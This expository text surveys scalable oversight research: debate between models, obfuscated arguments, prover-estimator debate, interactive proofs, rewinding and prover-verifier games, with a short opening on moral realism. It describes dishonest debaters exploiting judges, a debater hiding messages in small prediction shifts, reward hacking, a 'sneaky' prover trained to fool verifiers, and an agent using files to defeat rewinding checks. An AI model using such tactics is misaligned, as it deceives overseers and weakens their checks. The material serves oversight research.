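Moral realists think some value claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. They point out that people reason about right and wrong much as they reason about facts, and can conclude that a whole society was mistaken, as most people now do about societies that accepted slavery. Realists also argue that there can be a truth to find even when people disagree. Experts can disagree about a scientific question that has an answer, and two psychiatrists with different standards may disagree only because they haven't yet found out which standard is better.

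Anti-realists deny that such independent truths exist, but they disagree about what value claims are. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that people who make moral claims are trying to describe objective values, but that no such values exist, so the claims are false. Expressivists think that someone who calls a risk acceptable is mainly expressing an attitude or a plan. Relativists think the claim can be true, but only relative to somebody's standard. On any of these views, the psychiatrists may have still disagreed after reading the same responses because there was nothing further for them to discover. Anti-realists also ask how anyone could detect an objective value, since no instrument responds to one.

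Philosophers disagree about whether there are objective moral facts. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are such facts, and 26% towards anti-realism. The dispute bears less directly on claims like "this design is better for your users", because many anti-realists accept that a design can be objectively better at giving people what they want.

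Most of a reviewer's work is the same whether or not moral realism is true. Realists and anti-realists can both test a claim's factual assumptions, look for contradictions in the standard behind it, and check how that standard was applied. Realists have no easier way to test the standard itself, because they too have to rely on arguments and comparisons with other cases.

A relativist and a realist reviewer can disagree even when everyone in the company agrees. Suppose the director and all the employees accept the risk of three late salaries a year. A relativist who takes their shared standard as the relevant one will conclude that the risk is acceptable. A realist can treat their agreement as good evidence and still think they are all wrong. Both reviewers can sign a report that states who accepted the risk and by what standard, but a realist who thinks they are wrong has a reason to add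 an objection that nobody in the company shares.

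## Debate between two models before a human judge

Debate is a proposal for having two models do most of the work of finding and weighing the evidence for a claim. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game:

1. Two models see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
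4. One model's gain is the other's loss.

The proposal uses debate mainly to train models. A model that has learned to win such debates should give honest answers, and users could then accept its answers without holding a debate each time. But a company could also use a debate to check a single claim.

Suppose the payroll company asks two models, Alice and Bob, why the old service was slow. Alice says lock contention caused the slowdown. Bob says this happened only while the backup was running, and points out that the service was fast on a Tuesday when the backup failed. Alice objects that hardly anyone used the service that day. Bob replies that it handled 9,000 requests that Tuesday and 9,100 the day before. The judge can check this by looking up two counts in a log, without knowing anything about databases. If the backup had never failed, the debate might have ended in a disagreement that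 only an experiment could settle.

### Why honesty might win

The argument for debate has four main premises:

1. The judge can decide the last, smallest disagreement correctly, even if the original question was far too hard.
2. Lying is harder than refuting a lie.
3. Honesty is therefore the best strategy. In every Nash equilibrium of the game (a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy), both models try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.
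4. Training brings the models close to such an equilibrium and keeps them there.

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. One reason to expect it to hold is that a liar has to defend every part of a false argument, while the opponent can choose which part to attack. If one model makes ten points and its opponent shows that one is false, the opponent should win.

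This is also why a short debate can settle a question with a very long answer. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰, which is about a billion. She must also state how many are in the lower half of that range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half that is wrong. They repeat this with the half Bob picked, and after 30 rounds only one number is left. The judge only has to subtract in each round and then check whether that last number is prime.

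Irving and colleagues show that debate can in theory answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the calculation takes. So in theory debate can settle whether a set of jobs fits on three servers, even when the answer is no and a single agent may have no short certificate to prove it. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. When the debate is about a count of primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice got wrong, and nobody can count the primes below a number with several hundred digits.

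People have doubted each of the premises. Judges may believe whatever fits their existing opinions, as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, and a model could learn to exploit this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception, and whether lying is still harder when a statement isn't easy to fact-check. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that Irving and colleagues never formally analysed the game, so their premise about equilibria was an unproven hope. Training could also alternate between honesty and lying. If both models became honest, they might forget how to refute lies, and one could then win for a while by lying again.

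### Checking one step out of a million

Even if honest debaters win, the judge may not have time to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of it the judge must read. They define the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no values) that a judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of deciding correctly.

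The main tool in the debate is cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The calculation is modelled as a circuit, a network of gates that each work out one yes-or-no value from two others.

Suppose Alice claims that the payroll company doesn't have to pay an overtime request. A manager approved the hours and the employee signed the form. The request was late, but the director granted an exception. No court has been involved.

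| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manager approved the hours AND the employee signed | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The request was on time OR the director granted an exception | Yes | No |
| 3 | Gate 1 AND gate 2 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Gate 3 OR a court ordered payment | Yes | No |

Alice's values for gates 3 and 4 are wrong, but they follow correctly from what she wrote for gate 2, so checking them would not reveal an error. Bob points to gate 2. He wins because the judge sees that the request was late and the director granted an exception, but Alice wrote "no".

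An honest Bob can always find such a gate when Alice's claim is false. If Alice wrote "yes" for the final gate, Bob points to that gate, because it contradicts the claim. If Alice wrote "no", at least one value in the list is wrong, and Bob points to the earliest gate with a wrong value. That gate's inputs are correct, so its value can't follow from them. If Alice's claim is true and all the values are right, every gate Bob could point to will pass.

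For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads:

- log₂(*s*) bits to find out which gate Bob chose
- 1 bit for Alice's value at that gate
- 2 bits for the gate's inputs

The total is log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, which is 5 in the overtime example and 23 for a circuit of 2²⁰ gates (just over a million). Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit.

The paper's main theorem states that the questions a debate can settle before an efficient judge are exactly those for which the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, these are the questions in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class than PSPACE in which the judge may also use a table of advice prepared for all questions of a given length.) To show that so few bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues first let the models hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the judge's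 reasoning about that debate, and Bob points to one step in it.

A judge needs to read almost that much. Each bit the judge reads determines which of two places to look next, so a judge who reads *ℓ* bits has fewer than 2^*ℓ* possible places to look in all. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes at least 20 bits. The paper concludes that around 20 are also enough, whatever the problem's complexity, but that seems too low. If the judge's reasoning about a question of length *n* takes *n*³ gates, the paper's own formula gives about 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 bits, which is still very little to read.

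Counting bits doesn't measure how hard each judgement is. Anyone can see that "no OR yes" is yes, but if the disputed step is "this clause complies with employment law", the judge may need a lawyer's help and a day to decide.

The count also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge consistently gets one step in 10,000 wrong. A calculation with a million steps will contain about a hundred such steps. A dishonest Bob can point to any of them, or a dishonest Alice can put an error there. Random mistakes are less serious because a majority of several judges will usually be right.

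### Debaters with realistic computing power

An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), had already dealt with the assumption of unlimited computing power. It presents debates in which an honest model can win without doing much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power. The method is doubly efficient because the judge also does far less work than the models.

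It uses cross-examination too, but some of the steps are now questions for a person, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. If the whole argument has *T* steps, the honest model needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps of computing, while the number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is. (The classical theorems about checking a single untrusted model stop being true when steps depend on human judgement, which is why this method needs a second model.)

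People don't all judge a study in the same way, so the models argue about how likely a person is to make a given judgment. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice searches for studies and leaves one out, predicting that three quarters of people would say it had a clear flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

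Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore depends on a number *K* that limits how sensitive the conclusion is to these errors. If every human judgement's probability shifts by at most *ε*, the final answer's probability may shift by at most *Kε*. The number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², so the method saves little human work when small shifts in these probabilities can greatly change the final answer's probability.

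A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. With the constants in the paper's written protocol, even *K* = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's prediction. A more careful analysis would probably lower this number, and the version of the theorem proved in Lean uses different constants. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many are needed.

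A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the model's own calculation is short. For a large change to a program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Flaws that neither side can find

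One remedy is to write out only the parts in dispute, as in the game about counting primes. Alice divides a claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks the false one, and Alice divides that one again. This works only if Bob can tell which subclaim is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one model, Bob, knows that the other, Alice, has made a false claim but can't tell which claim it is. Alice says that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. A standard test quickly shows both models that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of the number. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which, and much of modern cryptography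 relies on nobody being able to do that.

This is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest model can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither side can find the flaw, although both know there is one. A judge could settle this example by running the test, but most questions have no such test. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks a step at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time, so the argument looks almost the same as a sound one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem had also arisen naturally in experiments by 2020.

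Their answer is to stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
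5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low, and loses reward if she gets the direction wrong. The protocol checks each estimate against Bob's own estimates one level down, except in the last round, when it uses the human's judgement.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model knows which. Bob can say that the main claim is false and still give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low, Alice gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of

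0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice can't profit from a flaw that neither Alice nor Bob can find. The paper proves that Bob can come close to this, on average, against any dishonest prover with a limited amount of extra computing. The bound on that computing contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide claims into only a few parts at a time.

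#### Stability

Even if Alice is honest, Bob could reject a good argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. To rule this out, the theorem requires the argument to be stable. A step is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, however the errors are correlated.

For example, suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and Alice concludes that most studies do. Fifty of those 200 findings would have to be wrong for her conclusion to be false. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that fifty are wrong is at most 4%, so *ρ* is 4. A mathematical proof with 300 steps fails if any step does, so its *ρ* is 300, and a 1% chance of error in each step leaves no guarantee that the proof is correct.

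An honest Alice can always win if her argument is stable. The possible reward grows by a factor of *ρ* each round. If Bob lies about the main claim, he must either switch to honest estimates or give the human judge a false one. Either way, he loses more than the lie has gained him so far.

Stability also affects how long training takes. In a six-round debate with ten subclaims per round, Bob would find a single flaw in about one debate in a million if he picked subclaims at random. If *ρ* is 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful training signal after roughly 4⁶, or about 4,000, debates.

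If the only argument Alice can give is unstable, Alice will usually lose even when the claim is true, so a loss doesn't show that the claim is false. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because an unstable argument doesn't help a false claim win. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check mathematical subclaims and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many imprecise pieces of evidence.

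The theorem also guarantees only average results, so although training rewards correct answers, the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The paper's first version, from June 2025, had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability with a different kind of probability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors.

### What an honest debater can still choose

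A debate can reach the right verdict while one of the models also influences what the judge believes about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. Many true facts would support that claim, and the model can choose ones that also suggest somebody neglected the maintenance. Nobody asked about neglect, and the opponent has no reason to dispute it.

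In one analysis of doubly-efficient debate, Alice predicts human judgements and shifts each prediction slightly up or down to encode a hidden message. If the shifts are small enough, they hardly affect who wins, because the opponent can't tell them from ordinary sampling error. But with a shift of Δ over *T* rounds, the information about the message in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it reaches a fixed share of the whole message.

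Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob also challenge the average error over a window of *W* rounds. Averaging tends to cancel out random errors but not a constant shift, so this check can detect shifts about √*W* times smaller than a one-round check can. In their theorem, an honest Alice with a true claim still wins with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice who uses a detectable shift wins with probability at most 1/150. However, the judge has to do more work, and the check catches only this way of passing on information, so it wouldn't stop a model from choosing which facts about the bridge to mention.

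The result matters most when a judge's opinion of one claim affects other decisions. For example, a manager may see examples that all involve the same supplier, correctly conclude from them that the old payroll service was slow, and also decide to drop that supplier.

### Experiments

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and each named a digit, one of them falsely. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that received only those pixels. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but when the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, which suggests that debaters should have to commit to an answer. However, the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel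 the way people can lie in words.

The best-known experiments with language models date from 2024. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read, and found that debate helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Kenton and colleagues also tested debate on mathematics, code and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and found smaller and less consistent gains. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that part of the earlier benefit came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check it.

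Both 2024 studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That makes consultancy look worse than it would if the model defended the answer it thought was right, as models normally do.

#### Human judges

The largest recent test with people is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people chose a statement before the exchange and again afterwards.

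| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several judges and weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains for a single judge and for weighted voting were statistically significant. The paper also says the benefit carried over to related points, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A single judge who read a debate was wrong 42% of the time, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The test was deliberately hard, because about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Even so, a company that needs to know whether a claim is true couldn't rely on a judge with that error rate.

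Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In more varied panels, a minority with the wrong answer gave in more often.

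#### AI judges and a single critic

Elasky and colleagues used a format closer to how somemight check an agent's work. One model solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Neither role requires the model to argue for an answer it would otherwise reject. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers.

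The table compares this with a version that has no critic. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Problems | Solver and critic | Judge | Solver's success rate | Judge's own success rate | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
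| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

Of the five differences, only the three large gains are statistically significant. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. A critic can have this effect by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails.

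On the programming tasks, the pair with the largest difference in success rates gained nothing, so a stronger solver wasn't enough. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge tested the critic's objections. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge did much less checking once there was a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. With only five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis. The gain for the first pair also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

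Letting the two models reply to each other made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave almost all of the benefit with fewer resources. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the judge learns the truth by narrowing a disagreement to a single point. But in these experiments the judge could see the whole problem and solution, and the models hadn't been trained for debate. Replies may help more when the work is too long for the judge to read.

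#### Training with debate

Debate was originally intended for training models, and evidence on that use is recent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with the usual way of training a model on another model's judgements. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. They also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

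Stronger models may be harder to judge. In 2025, Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but success rates fell for all four as the model grew stronger.

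## Checking a single model by questioning it

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. A company that doesn't trust any of its models can't count on that, but it may still be able to check a single model by asking it questions that would probably expose a false answer.

Interactive proofs check mathematical claims by questioning whoever makes them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced them in 1985, as did László Babai independently. A powerful but untrusted prover states an answer, and a verifier with much less computing power asks questions, partly at random, before accepting or rejecting it. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a right answer, but any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a wrong one. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) explains that the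 purpose is to let the verifier use far fewer resources than it would need to solve the problem.

Suppose a service crashes whenever caching or encryption is on, and an agent has to count the combinations of these two settings that crash it. Let *x* be 1 if caching is on and 0 if it is off, and let *y* do the same for encryption. The formula

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*

is 1 when the service crashes and 0 when it doesn't, so the right count is the sum of its four values, which is 3. With 50 settings there would be more than 10¹⁵ values to add up. A method called the sum-check protocol catches a wrong total without adding them. Here the agent claims that the total is 4:

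1. The verifier asks for *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) as a formula in *x*. The right formula is *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim, the agent has to send a different one, such as 2*x* + 1.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and puts it in place of *x*. The agent's formula gives 21, while the right one gives 11. The agent now has to defend 21.
3. The verifier asks for *g*(10, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The right formula is 10 − 9*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The agent needs a total of 21, so it sends 10 + *y*.
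4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and works out *g*(10, 7) for itself. The result is −53, but the agent's formula gives 17, so the verifier rejects the claim.

These formulas are straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once. If the verifier picks from 1,000 numbers, the agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping detection in each round. A formula of this kind with fifty settings would take 50 rounds to check, with at most a 5% chance of a false pass. Picking from a wider range of numbers would reduce that chance.

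In 1992 Adi Shamir used this approach to show that interactive proofs with a single prover can, in theory, settle every question in PSPACE, the same class of questions that debate can settle.

### Answers that have no formula

Having the formula let the verifier work out *g*(10, 7) in the last step, even though no setting can have the value 10. Many claims depend instead on an oracle, a source of answers that the verifier can consult but not inspect, such as a lawyer's judgement or a database. A lawyer can judge a contract with or without a certain clause, but not one in which the clause is "10 times present". Shamir's method needs answers for such impossible values, so it doesn't work for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle.

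In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no interactive proof can efficiently check every computation of this kind. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives an intuitive reason. If the output depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Suppose an agent reports that a lawyer would accept all 1,000 clauses of a contract. If the lawyer would reject even one, the report is false, but a verifier that asks the lawyer about 90 random clauses will miss the bad one 91% of the time. In a debate, the opponent could point to it.

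### Spot checks on a robust conclusion

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by considering only *ε*-robust computations, meaning those whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose an agent labels 10,000 messages from employees and reports that most of them are complaints. A person decides what counts as a complaint, and by that person's standard only 45% are. To get a majority, the agent must have mislabelled more than 5% of the messages. Each random check therefore has more than a 5% chance of finding a wrong label, and the probability that *k* checks all miss is at most

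(1 − *ε*)ᵏ.

With *ε* = 5% and 90 checks, this is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The number of messages doesn't appear in the formula, so 90 checks would also be enough for ten million.

The agent has to fix its labels before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could give the right label for those 90 messages and claim that the wrong ones were elsewhere. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols prevents this with a hash tree:

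1. The agent labels every message and computes a hash of each label together with its message. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one is left, which it sends to the verifier.
2. The agent proves, with an existing cryptographic method, that a list of labels with this final hash leads to the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the list. The agent reveals the labels there, along with the hashes that connect each one to the final hash (14 per label for 10,000 messages).
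4. The verifier asks the person about the same messages and rejects the report if any label is wrong.

To change a label after the first step, the agent would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which should be infeasible for a good hash function. The protection therefore holds only against an agent with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that works against unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the verifier. The work it requires also grows with the number of stages when the answers at one stage determine the questions at the next.

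A third protocol needs only one oracle query and doesn't require the computation to be robust. But the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial, so that a false list of answers disagrees with it almost everywhere, as a false formula does in the sum-check protocol. The protocol can therefore work with a database, which a programmer can convert into such a polynomial, but not with a human expert such as a lawyer.

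### Restoring the model to a saved state

A model is software, so whoever runs it can save its state and restore it later. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) had already named the ability to simulate a model as a promising addition to proofs in which the verifier is itself a trained model. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues replace the hash tree with saving and restoring. The verifier saves the model's state after the model has worked out its answers, asks one question, restores the saved state, and asks the next.

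After each restore, the model has no record of the earlier questions, so it can't fit one answer to another. Its replies to all possible questions from the saved state are effectively a fixed list, even if nobody writes the list down. The model can still give false answers, but they have to be part of that fixed list, where spot checks can catch them. Restoring the model between questions also protects the proof that the answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier tests whether a few scattered places in that proof are consistent, and a model that had a record of all those places could invent values that fit together.

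Without hashes, the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues adapted Flock, a fast proof system for ordinary calculations, to work without hashes, and their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the original.

The oracle in their main experiment is an image classifier like the one that judged Irving and colleagues' debates about handwritten digits. The claim to check is that the classifier picks a particular digit for most of a large set of random six-pixel views of a picture. For a typical picture, about 30% of the classifier's answers could change without reversing the majority. The table gives medians over about 50 pictures, with times shown as multiples of the time needed to go through every view directly.

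| Number of views | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 67 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of queries hardly changes, as the formula for spot checks predicts. The verifier saves time only above about seven million views, but the experiment stored the classifier's answers in a table, where looking one up takes almost no time. If each answer took a person ten minutes, the number of queries would matter far more, because 76 queries would take nearly 13 hours. However, Guan and colleagues set the chance of a false pass at about one in a trillion, and 13 spot checks would be enough to bring it down to 1%.

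The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but the verifier didn't need a prover for this task. As Guan and colleagues acknowledge, it could have asked the classifier about roughly 76 random views and estimated the majority. The task with the employees' messages doesn't need a prover either, for the same reason. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated than taking a majority, or uses early answers to choose later questions, and the experiment included neither. The researchers also selected pictures for which the majority was robust.

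#### What rewinding assumes

The most important assumption is that the model has no memory outside the saved state. An agent that can write files or send messages could record each question and read it back after the restore, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The verifier would have to cut off the agent's tools or restore everything those tools can reach. The saved state must also include any random numbers the model uses. A company can meet these conditions for a model on its own machines, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet has to trust the provider to meet them. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of saving and restoring, though restoring a large model means copying its state each time.

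Both papers treat the oracle as a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question, but people aren't always that consistent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that research on checking models usually assumes a checker who makes no mistakes. Repeating the protocol won't correct a mistake that the person makes every time.

Even an honest model could fail these checks, because the theorems let it consult the oracle for every answer, while in practice it would have to predict what a person would say. A model that predicts correctly 99% of the time would pass 90 checks in a row only about 40% of the time. The verifier could allow some mismatches, but it would then need more checks. For example, a verifier that makes 400 checks and allows up to ten mismatches would reject this model less than 1% of the time, and would still accept a false output only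 about 1% of the time if *ε* is 5%.

### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and an output that changes when a few of their answers change isn't very meaningful. This is a good argument when the output is a total or an average, such as the number of studies that support a drug.

But the argument seems too optimistic about the kind of work that motivates both papers. Chen and colleagues begin with a model that drafts a legal contract, where even one bad passage is a failure. Guan and colleagues begin with a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to find out which laws the company broke, and a single email might settle that. Claims such as "no file contains a password" have the same problem, and so does any long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

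Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make more tasks robust, for instance by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against occasional human mistakes, but not much against a dishonest model, which can choose where to lie. Suppose five lawyers judge each of the contract's 1,000 clauses, and all five would reject one clause. The model can get that clause accepted by misreporting just three of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%, compared with 0.1% when one lawyer judged each clause. The verifier would need to check almost 4,000 answers to have a 99% chance of finding a false one.

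The verifier also has to know *ε* in advance to decide how many checks to make, and *ε* depends on the true answers. If only 20% of the employees' messages are complaints, 13 checks are enough to reduce the chance of a false pass to 1%. If 49% are complaints, *ε* is 1% and the verifier needs 459 checks. A verifier that assumes a clear majority either way gets no guarantee when the result is close.

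Finally, the verifier needs an exact description of the computation, including which questions to ask and how the answers determine the output. Such a description exists for counting complaints, but not for finding out why a payroll service was slow. The open problems that Chen and colleagues list include how to handle tasks that the verifier doesn't know how to do, and which realistic tasks are robust.

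### Training a model to prove its answers

A protocol is of little use if the model can't act as the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do this. They call a model self-proving if, for most questions of a given kind, it gives an answer and then gets a fixed verification program to accept it as correct.

A user can use a sound verifier to check the answer to a particular question, which isn't possible from a model's average accuracy. The verifier rejects wrong answers to any question, whichever model they come from. If a self-proving model fails to prove an answer, the user at least knows not to rely on it.

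The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. The proof was a certificate like the −6 and 11 for 899 and 493, so the verifier didn't need to ask any questions.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs that pass | 98.9% | 78.3% |
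| Examples that include steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The first row shows that a model can be right almost every time without being able to prove anything. Including the steps helped most, and the models could then prove answers that took more steps than the examples had shown. The main limitation is that someone has to write a sound verifier for each task.

Rewarding a model when a verifier accepts its work has since become a standard way to train large models, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues regard this as an implementation of their method. But the verifier is often a program that compares the model's answer with a known one, so a user who asks a new question gets an answer without a proof.

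### Training a model to be easy to check

When nobody can write a sound verifier, researchers can train one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds to judge each one made more mistakes. They then trained a model, the prover, together with a much smaller verifier, in repeated rounds:

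1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover gets one of two instructions. When it has to be helpful, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When it has to be sneaky, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round begins.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, and by the end they judged them about as accurately as they judged the original model's solutions. This is encouraging because the training rewarded solutions that a small model could check, not ones that people could. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

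The method worked when the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. Training became unstable when the verifier was a tenth of that size. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. A trained verifier is also not proven to be sound, and Kirchner and colleagues could show only that particular attacks on it became harder.

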